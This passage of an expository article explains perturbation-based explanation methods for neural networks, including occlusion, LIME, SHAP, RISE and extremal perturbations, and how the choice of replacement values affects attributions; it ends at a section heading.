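# Perturbation-based explanations of neural networks: what counts as a faithful perturbation

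## What is a perturbation-based explanation?

A perturbation-based explanation estimates which parts of an input drove a neural network's output. A researcher changes part of the input, for example by greying out a patch of a photograph or swapping a word for a synonym, then runs the network again and compares the two outputs. A large difference is evidence that the altered part mattered. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) traces the approach to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who covered parts of images with plain grey masks. Researchers have since applied it to video, text and software code. Much of its appeal is that anyone who can run a model can use it, without access to the model's internals.

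There are far too many possible perturbations to try them all. An input with only 20 parts has over a million subsets that could be removed, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Every method therefore tries only some perturbations, and which ones it tries affects the explanation.

Clinicians can use such explanations to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and developers can use them to find out why a model makes a particular mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a wrong explanation can lead the clinician to rely on the model for bad reasons and the developer to fix the wrong thing. A borrower who is refused credit and given the wrong reasons may never check the entry in the credit file that caused the refusal. In the United States, the official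 interpretation published by the CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that a person subject to automated credit scoring is entitled to an explanation good enough to let them challenge the decision.

### Models, features and masks

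The model here is a trained neural network classifier, a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns one number for each class. In the usual construction, described in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer usually ends in a softmax, which turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1.

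The number for class c, written f_c(x), is the class score. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and an explanation concerns the model's original prediction even when it is wrong. If a network labels a photograph "dog" with a score of 0.9, and greying out the muzzle changes the label to "cat", the quantity to track is still the dog score. Shanklin and colleagues hold the class fixed in this way throughout. The score can also fall a lot, for example from 0.9 to 0.6, while the label stays "dog".

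A feature is a unit of input that one can keep or change, such as a pixel, an image patch or a word. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature of a sensor recording as one sensor's reading at one time step, so three sensors over a hundred time steps give 300 features.

A mask m holds one entry per feature, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "replace". The replacement value b (papers often call it the baseline or the reference) supplies what goes in the gap. Together they give the perturbed input x′:

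x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

The multiplication is feature by feature. With x = (5, 2, 7), m = (1, 0, 1) and b = (4, 4, 4), the perturbed input is (5, 4, 7), because the mask replaces the middle feature's value, 2, with 4. For images, *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses an average colour or random noise as b. It also uses blur, which does not quite fit the formula because the mask then controls how strongly the image is blurred at each pixel.

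Fong and Vedaldi let mask entries take any value between 0 and 1, which lets them search for a good mask by gradient descent. Queen and colleagues object to this for time series. Suppose a model responds to whichever reading is the largest, and the readings include a 10 and a 4. A mask that multiplies the 10 by 0.5 and the 4 by 0.9 leaves 5 and 3.6. The first is still larger, so the prediction stays the same. But if the mask values are read as importance scores, the 4 ranks above the 10. Their method, TimeX, uses only masks of zeros and ones.

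Queen and colleagues also write the network as two parts, an encoder G and a predictor F. The encoder turns the input x into a vector of internal activations, z = G(x), called the hidden representation. The predictor turns z into class scores, so the whole model is F(G(x)). Most perturbation methods examine only the output of F.

### Removing features and keeping them

One can use a mask to remove a few features and see whether the score falls, or to keep a few, replace everything else, and see whether the score holds. Fong and Vedaldi call these experiments the deletion game and the preservation game. If the score holds in the preservation game, the kept features are a sufficient set. The two experiments are not mirror images of each other, as a very small example shows.

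One example is a rule with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is also 1; otherwise it is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), and the replacement value is 0.

| Features set to zero | Perturbed input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| x1 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| x2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| x3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
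| x1 and x2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Zeroing x1 alone changes the output, while zeroing x2 or x3 alone does not. But x2 and x3 still matter, because the output needs at least one of them and falls to 0 when both are zeroed. The keeping experiment shows this dependence directly, since keeping only x1 does not hold the output at 1, but keeping {x1, x2} or {x1, x3} does.

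The "or" half of this rule has a known weakness. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a small network whose two inputs both equal 1 and whose output is at its maximum. Setting either input alone to 0 does not change the output. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is also zero there, so using plain gradients instead of perturbations does not help.

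The redundancy in these toy rules apparently also occurs in image classifiers. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) counted the minimal sets of patches that sufficed for a confident classification, and found about two per image when the sets could share no patch and about five when they could share one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) found that for some images a small patch was enough to classify the object, yet deleting that patch did not lower the network's confidence. Real scores are graded, so the masking is rarely as complete as in the table.

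Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit-scoring penalty that applies if either of two factors in an application is adverse. When both are adverse, replacing only one does not remove the penalty, so an explanation that replaces one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

They also give a case where one-at-a-time replacement works better. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise a default score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Replacing one feature at a time detects the joint effect, since correcting either of the two interacting factors removes the whole 4. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over many combinations of features, assigns 2 to each. A notice with room for two reasons then lists delinquency and inquiries, and omits the two factors whose correction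 would help this applicant most. One-at-a-time replacement misses effects that any one of several factors can produce, and Shapley values, the usual remedy, can understate factors that act only together. Which error is worse depends on what the applicant needs the notice for.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model does, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

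Ivanovs and colleagues describe a case that shows how a convincing explanation can differ from a faithful one. A classifier identified horses in a standard image collection with unusually high precision because it had learned to respond to a copyright tag on some of the horse pictures. When the tag was added to a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the picture "horse". A heatmap highlighting the animal's head and legs would have satisfied most viewers, but it would have hidden the fault. A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the tag, even though a tag seems an implausible reason to label a picture "horse".

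Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor human performance can measure faithfulness. They imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They also think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, so the useful question is how faithful it is for a given model and given inputs.

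*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since researchers can only test for it through indirect measures whose results vary across tasks and models. Shanklin and colleagues seem to offer the best diagnosis of why. A bare list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to support it, and we can't judge whether the list is faithful until someone specifies which claim it makes. For the toy rule at (1, 1, 1), the list "x1" is true on the dependence reading and false on the sufficiency reading.

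### Three choices behind every explanation

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. A slightly different division is more useful for judging whether a perturbation is faithful: what replaces a feature, what the perturbation must preserve, and which part of the model's behaviour is explained. Covert and colleagues treat the search for a small set of features that keeps the score high as one way of summarising influence. Treating the preservation requirement as a separate choice makes it easier to see how much depends on it.

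How important a feature looks can depend on what replaces it, even when the rule and the input stay the same. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the toy rule's output from 1 to 0, and so does setting x2 and x3 to 0 together, so x1 and the pair look equally important. If fair coin flips between 0 and 1 replace the removed features instead, the average output falls to 1/2 when x1 is randomised and to 3/4 when x2 and x3 are, so the drop for x1 is twice the drop for the pair.

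Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it when the reference is (1, 0), because the first already equals its reference value. They conclude that every method for attributing a prediction to features makes assumptions, and that both answers are valid for their respective comparisons.

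Covert and colleagues argue that averaging the model's output over the values that the remaining features make likely is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the toy rule, if x2 and x3 always matched in the training data, then x3 = 1 would imply x2 = 1, and removing x2 this way would put the 1 back. It would also avoid feeding the model (1, 0, 1), an input unlike any in its training data. But the argument starts from a data distribution, and a developer who wants to know how the function behaves outside that distribution has no obvious reason to accept that starting point.

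**What must be preserved.** A perturbation may be required to preserve the predicted label or to keep the class score nearly constant. The photograph whose dog score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 meets the first requirement but not the second. The requirement must also specify how many replacements the prediction has to hold for. In the toy rule, x1 alone looks sufficient when x2 and x3 are replaced with 1, but not when they are replaced with 0. Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast methods that estimate importance from a sample of perturbations with methods that prove the prediction holds for every change to the features left out of the explanation. The set {x1, x2} meets that stricter standard, since the output stays at 1 whatever x3 is.

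Fong and Vedaldi distinguish explaining *what* a network has learned to do, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs, from explaining *how* its internal mechanisms do it, and they concentrate on the "what". For example, two networks can both implement the toy rule, and so agree on all eight possible inputs, while using different encoders. Network A's encoder produces the hidden representation (x1, the larger of x2 and x3), and network B's produces (x1, x2 + x3). Setting x2 to zero at (1, 1, 1) leaves A's representation at (1, 1) but changes B's from (1, 2) to (1, 1).

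No experiment on the outputs can distinguish two models that make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes such models also have the same reasoning process, and so counts a method as unfaithful if it explains them differently. They record this assumption without defending it. Queen and colleagues set a stricter requirement by training a second model to reproduce the distances between the original's hidden representations as well as its predictions. A perturbation can therefore still count even if it doesn't change the label.

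## How do the main methods turn perturbed predictions into an explanation?

The toy rule's table lists an output for each of the eight ways of zeroing its three inputs. An explanation must reduce those eight outputs to three scores or a short list of features, and much of the difference between methods is in how they do this. We can write the table as a function v(S), the model's output when it keeps the features in the set S and replacement values fill in the rest. For the toy rule, with zero as the replacement value, v(S) is 1 for {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x1, x2, x3}, and 0 for the other five sets.

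Covert and colleagues describe a method by three independent choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarise v, which the first two choices determine. They built more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices.

### Covering one region at a time

The simplest method removes one feature, i, and records the drop, v(all features) − v(all features except i). Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. They wanted to find out whether a classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings.

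In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and, if the ball stayed visible, made "tennis ball" the top label. In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the most active feature map (a grid of internal activations) in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car. Because these images were hand-picked, they show that the network can rely on the object, but not how often it does.

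For the toy rule, occlusion gives x1 a score of 1, and gives x2 and x3 scores of 0 because of the redundancy described earlier. A larger square can hide two neighbouring redundant patches at once, but it makes the map coarser.

### Fitting a simple model to many perturbations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed removing many features at once and using a regression to separate their effects. Their method, LIME, first divides a photograph into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It draws random masks over the patches, greys out the ones each mask drops, and runs the model on every altered image. It then gives each result a weight

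w = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off. Finally it fits a linear model, b0 + b1z1 + … + bdzd, to the recorded scores by weighted least squares. Here zi is 1 if the mask keeps patch i and 0 if not, and the coefficient bi is the patch's attribution. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues select a fixed number of patches or words before the final fit, for example ten patches per image.

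The coefficients depend on the width σ, and nothing in the model determines which σ is right. If all eight masks of the toy rule get equal weight, the coefficients are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 (leaving out the selection step). As σ shrinks, the original input and the masks that remove a single feature dominate the fit, and the coefficients approach occlusion's 1, 0 and 0.

A linear model can also fit poorly. With equal weights, the fitted model predicts 1/2 when only x1 remains, but the rule outputs 0. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the sampled perturbations. They also point out that the choice of features limits what LIME can find. If a network labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

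LIME has nonetheless exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". In the training set, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. This is better evidence than a convincing heatmap, because the word counts independently confirm that the classifier had a shortcut available.

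### Averaging over every order: Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that three requirements leave only one possible set of additive scores:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, added to a base value for the input with every feature removed, equal the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
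- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

The scores that satisfy all three are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

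where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the set S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So one can imagine adding the features one by one in a random order, crediting each with the change it causes, and averaging over all orders. The toy rule has six.

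| Order in which the features join | Feature that raises the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | x3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x1 |

x1 gets the credit in four of the six orders, and x2 and x3 in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Occlusion measures only the effect of adding a feature last, so it gives x2 and x3 nothing. The two methods differ more on the two-input network of Shrikumar and colleagues, where occlusion scores both inputs at 0 and Shapley values split the credit equally.

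But because Shapley values are averages, they don't show how much the output will change when one particular feature is removed from the input. For example, at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, the linear model 2/3·x1 + 1/6·x2 + 1/6·x3 has the same output and the same Shapley values as the toy rule. Removing x2 lowers the linear model's output by 1/6 but leaves the toy rule's output unchanged.

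Lundberg and Lee also connected Shapley values to LIME. If the regression has no penalty for complexity and the weight of each mask is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the full set and the empty set, so the fit must match the model at both. For the toy rule the other six masks all have weight 1/3, and the regression returns 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. LIME's own weights favour masks close to the original input, whereas these favour masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. Lundberg and Lee call the regression version Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it can use a sample of masks when there are too many to try.

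The uniqueness result holds only for a given v. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output given the kept features, and the theorem doesn't determine whether that average should account for correlations between kept and removed features.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without the regression. A pixel's importance is simply the average class score over random masks that keep the pixel. With N masks M_1, …, M_N, the estimate for pixel u is

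importance(u) = [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] · Σ_i f(x·M_i) · M_i(u)

where E[M] is the average mask value, so each mask counts in proportion to the score it leaves.

Switching pixels on and off independently would create too many possible masks to handle, and tiny pixel-level changes can change a network's score sharply for no visible reason. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a 7 by 7 grid, turn each cell on with probability 1/2, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount.

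RISE scores the toy rule's inputs at 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. If the rule had a fourth input that it ignored, that input would score 3/8, the average output over all masks. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another, and a warm colour on the map does not by itself mean that a pixel helped.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which a network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep were rare in the training data.

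The RISE paper compares RISE with other methods by insertion and deletion. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image, most important first, and averages the class score along the way, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and lower is better. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727 for insertion, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.662 for a sliding window. For deletion, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and the sliding window 0.142. However, RISE used 8,000 masks per image and LIME used 1,000, while the sliding window's settings allow only 441 positions. RISE beat the other methods as configured, but some of its lead may come from the extra calls to the network.

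### Searching for a single mask

All these methods spread their effort over many perturbations and then average. Fong and Vedaldi instead search for one good mask by gradient descent. With m as the mask and f_c(x′) as the class score of the perturbed image, the deletion game minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(x′)

The first term penalises removing pixels, so the search is for the smallest removal that sharply lowers the score. The preservation game minimises λ · Σm − f_c(x′), which favours a small sufficient set. On the toy rule, with a small λ, the deletion game removes x1 alone. The preservation game keeps either {x1, x2} or {x1, x3}, and the choice is arbitrary.

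Without constraints, the search tends to find intricate masks that exploit quirks of the network instead of hiding the object. Fong and Vedaldi counter this in three ways. They optimise a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarge it eightfold. They add a total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask entries and so discourages ragged edges. They also randomly shift the image by a few pixels during the search, so that a mask that works only in one exact position scores badly.

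Fong and Vedaldi's method produces an actual edit to the image, so anyone can check its explanation against a rival one. For a photograph of a truck, their mask highlighted a different region from another method's heatmap, which highlighted the back bumper. Perturbing a box placed according to their mask sharply lowered the "truck" score, while perturbing a box over the bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

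Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, found a flaw in this scheme. The objective adds up a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different penalty weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to say which is better. The problem arises even with the toy rule. In the preservation game, the objective to be minimized is 2λ − 1 when the mask keeps {x1, x2} and 0 when it keeps nothing, so the best mask is empty once λ exceeds 1/2.

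The extremal perturbation method fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the mask of that area that keeps the score highest. It enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and penalising any departure from the ideal sorted list. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, that list is eight zeros followed by two ones. The method builds every mask from overlapping soft-edged discs, so it needs no separate penalty to keep the mask smooth. It repeats the search for six areas between 5% and 80% of the image and reports the smallest mask whose score matches that of the original image, which is called an extremal perturbation.

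The area sweep also shows how the score changes as more of the image is kept. Up to the reported area, a larger optimal mask gave at least as high a score as a smaller one in 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

Fong and colleagues argue that one extremal mask describes a family of perturbations, because no smaller mask can reach the same score. That holds only if gradient descent finds the best mask at each area, which is not guaranteed for a deep network. With six areas, the true minimum area could also lie between two of them.

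They also report results on the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring point falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. On one standard test set, extremal perturbations scored 88.0% with the VGG16 network, and RISE scored 86.9%. With ResNet50, extremal perturbations scored 88.9%, behind Grad-CAM (90.4%), which uses gradients and internal activations. However, the pointing game measures agreement with people, so a perfectly faithful map of the horse classifier that had learned to detect a copyright tag would score poorly, because it would highlight the tag instead of the horse.

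### The three choices side by side

The table sets out each method's choices as Covert and colleagues classify them, with the number of model calls in typical published settings.

| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour recorded | Summary | Model calls per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Grey or zero square | Class probability | Drop at each position | 441 for a 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image |
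| LIME (images) | Grey superpixels | Class probability | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| SHAP | Average over other values of the feature | Model output | Average change over all orders | 2^d if exact; fewer with sampling |
| RISE | Zeros | Class probability | Mean score over masks that keep the pixel | 4,000 (VGG16) or 8,000 (ResNet50) |
| Meaningful perturbation | Blur, constant colour or noise | Class probability | Small mask whose removal lowers the score | 300 steps, each with a gradient |
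| Extremal perturbation | Blur | Class score before the softmax | Mask of fixed area that keeps the score highest | 9,600 steps (1,600 for each of six areas), each with a gradient |

Occlusion, LIME for images and RISE remove features in much the same way and record the same behaviour. On the toy rule they still give different scores, respectively (1, 0, 0), (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) and (3/4, 1/2, 1/2), only because they summarize that behaviour differently. Explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement can occur without any method being wrong, because the methods compute different things.

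The middle choice, which behaviour to record, gets less attention because all six methods record an output of the model. LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, records how well the prediction matches the true label. Scores for the output and scores for accuracy can have opposite signs when the model is wrong. If a black fleece leads a network to label a sheep "cow", the fleece has a positive score for the "cow" output and usually a negative score for accuracy. Covert and colleagues add that a hidden layer could be recorded in the same way.

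### What an explanation costs

Of the six methods, only occlusion can be calculated exactly with a number of model calls that grows in proportion to the number of features. Exact Shapley values require every subset of features, which takes 8 model calls for the toy rule and about 18 billion billion for an image cut into 64 regions. If v averages over 100 background examples, each subset takes 100 calls. Sampling makes the number of calls manageable but adds random error, and Petsiuk and colleagues concede that it sometimes leaves their maps noisy.

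Comparing methods by how many times they call the model can be misleading. Fong and Vedaldi contrast their 300 iterations with LIME's 5,000 samples, but each of their iterations also computes a gradient, which requires access to the network's internals. Petsiuk and colleagues consider that requirement a disadvantage, because RISE and LIME need only the outputs. Running time also depends heavily on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes.

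Another way to save time is to train a second network that produces the mask in a single pass. Covert and colleagues list several such methods and expect more. This shifts computation from explaining to training, and the user has to trust both networks.

Recent work has tried to make the search more efficient. Greedy search, a strong but slow method, cuts the image into regions and repeatedly adds whichever remaining region raises the score most. The number of model calls grows with the square of the number of regions, reaching about 4,080 for 64 regions. Greedy search can also start badly when regions matter only in combination. On the toy rule, every first step leaves the output at 0, so the first choice is arbitrary.

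TRACE, the method in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), finds a good group of regions before starting a greedy search. It samples masks that each keep exactly k regions, runs the model on them, and selects the best-scoring ones. It then makes the regions in those masks more likely to be sampled in the next round. After several rounds, it starts the greedy search from the best mask found.

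This raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on images that CLIP ViT-L/14 (a large vision model trained on captioned pictures) classified correctly, and it used fewer calls than greedy search alone. On ResNet-101, the score rose less, from 0.841 to 0.848, and calls fell from about 4,080 to 3,730. CoPAIR, a simpler starting method from the same paper, tests large regions singly and in pairs. It did better than TRACE on a second CLIP model but slightly worse than greedy search alone on ResNet-101.

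When a task needs only a small set of regions, TRACE can stop at its best mask. Gu and colleagues tried this on wrong answers that the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave to questions about pictures. Applying the mask corrected 255 of 270 answers, compared with 196 for the better of two methods that use gradients or activations.

The gains in insertion came with worse deletion scores, which Gu and colleagues play down. The scores rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on the second CLIP model for correctly classified images. This is likely because TRACE, by default, scores a mask only by how well the kept regions preserve the prediction, not by how far removing them lowers the score.

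## What should replace a feature that is taken away?

A trained network needs a number in every input slot, so all of these methods must replace the features they remove. Grey squares, zeros and blur do this without using any other data. The alternatives take replacement values from real examples or from a model of them. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of replacement is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. In the formulas below, S denotes the set of kept features, x_S their values, and R the set of removed features.

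### Fixed values, blur and noise

With a fixed replacement value b, the score for a set S is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

This takes one model call per mask, but it assumes that b represents the feature's absence, and often no value does. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels are 0, so replacing one with 0 changes nothing and the pixel gets no weight. But blank pixels can matter. Ink across the open top of a 4 would turn it into a 9. *EMaP* (Vu, Mai and Thai, 2025) tested a version of LIME that multiplies each pixel by a random number, and it also gave the background no weight, because multiplying 0 by any number leaves it at 0.

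Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard an explanation's dependence on the reference b as useful. To explain a refused loan, they suggest a reference that copies the applicant's age and other fixed traits. Those traits then get no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. When no single reference is compelling, they suggest averaging over references drawn at random from the data.

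Blurring replaces a feature with a smoothed version of itself, so it mainly removes evidence that lies in fine detail. If a network labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, blurring wouldn't remove that evidence. Random noise would remove the tone, but it adds a texture, and a network's scores on noisy images can be badly miscalibrated. Insertion and deletion scores also depend on the choice of replacement, because computing them requires a replacement value.

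### Drawing the replacement from data

Marginal replacement fills the gap with values from another record, chosen without regard to the kept features, and averages over many draws:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Here X_R stands for the removed features' values in a randomly chosen record. This assumes either that the features are independent or that the model's response to a mixture of two records is worth knowing. Conditional replacement draws only from records that agree with the kept features:

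v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

The two averages are the same when the features are independent. Marginal replacement is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The data manifold is the part of input space, usually small, where real data lies.

Conditional replacement requires an estimate of the conditional distribution, which the raw data can rarely provide. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value in an input is unique, the only matching record is the input itself. The first feature added then gets the entire attribution, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. In their data on 442 diabetes patients, adding a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index and sex identical scores. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on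 how close a match must be.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives two ways to learn the conditional average. The first method trains a generative model in which one encoder compresses each full input into a short code, a second encoder predicts that code from the kept features alone, and a decoder turns the prediction into a complete input. The second method trains a surrogate model to predict f(x) directly from masked inputs, without filling in the missing features. The surrogate that minimizes squared error is the conditional average.

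On MNIST, the squared error was 0.0448 for marginal replacement, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the surrogate. On a small survey of drug use, where Frye and colleagues could count matching records directly, the surrogate's error was 0.0441, close to the best achievable error of 0.0436. So the surrogate estimates the conditional average well, at least on data this simple. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative method, but it has to be retrained for every model it explains. These comparisons don't test whether the conditional average is the right target.

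*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang et al., 2019) introduced FIDO, a method for photographs. Like Fong and Vedaldi's method, FIDO searches for a mask, but it uses a generative model to fill the removed region with content that suits the surrounding pixels. TimeX++, a method for time series, also trains a generator. As with the matching inputs in the toy rule, a good infill can restore what the mask removed. If the mask removes a dog's muzzle but leaves its body, the generator may fill in another muzzle, making the muzzle look unimportant even if the network relies on it.

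### A feature that copies another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example of the same problem. Let x1 be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let x2 always equal x1. The model outputs x1 and ignores x2. The input is (1, 1).

| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
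| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when x2 is the sole feature kept. Marginal replacement then draws x1 without regard to x2, so x1 is 0 half the time. Conditional replacement draws x1 given that x2 = 1, which means x1 is always 1 as well.

The output is 1 and its average is 1/2, so marginal and conditional replacement both divide the difference of 1/2 between the features. Under marginal replacement, x1 adds 1/2 whether it joins first or second and x2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1/2, 0). Under conditional replacement, whichever feature joins first adds 1/2, because either coin determines the other. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/4, 1/4), so half the credit goes to x2, which the model never uses. A fixed replacement value of 0 gives (1, 0), and a fixed value of 1 gives (0, 0).

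Marginal replacement also requires choosing whether to draw the removed features together from one record or separately from several. The choice makes no difference here, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that it matters for a model that multiplies the two coins. The average output is 1/2 if both coins come from one record and 1/4 if they come from two, so the total credit at (1, 1) is 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

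### The case for being true to the model

Janzing and colleagues consider it a mistake to give x2 a quarter. They distinguish the features of a person or object in the world from the numbers fed to the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, so the natural way to test their effect is to set some of them and let the rest vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, which distinguishes setting a variable from observing it, this gives the marginal average. Observing x2 = 1 tells us that x1 = 1, but setting the input x2 to 1 does not change x1. The argument does not require knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

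Lundberg and Lee define SHAP scores with the conditional average, but Kernel SHAP approximates them by sampling the removed features as if they were independent of the kept ones. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong, so researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately make it worse.

Their experiments add less than their argument does. They used linear models and took each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that this product is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured conditional replacement.

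Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view through axioms. Their dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects f. They fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten features in the diabetes data, and conditional replacement still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a forbidden feature could therefore get a false alarm.

They also correct the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP. Scoring each feature by how much the output changes when features are added in one fixed order also satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three requirements, so those requirements don't single out Shapley values. The theorem needs a fourth requirement, symmetry, which gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles.

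A formal reply to the dummy objection is that Shapley's dummy axiom concerns v, not f, and x2 affects v in the conditional column of the table. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates the axiom so that a feature must score 0 only if it affects neither the model's output nor the probability of the input. The copied coin affects that probability, since (1, 0) never occurs. The paper also proposes a compromise that weights the model's output by the probability of the input. With (0, 0) as the reference, this compromise gives (1/4, 1/4) on the coins too. The formal reply shows that conditional scores are coherent, but someone who sees "1/4" next to x2 may still take it for a fact about the model.

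### The case for staying on the data manifold

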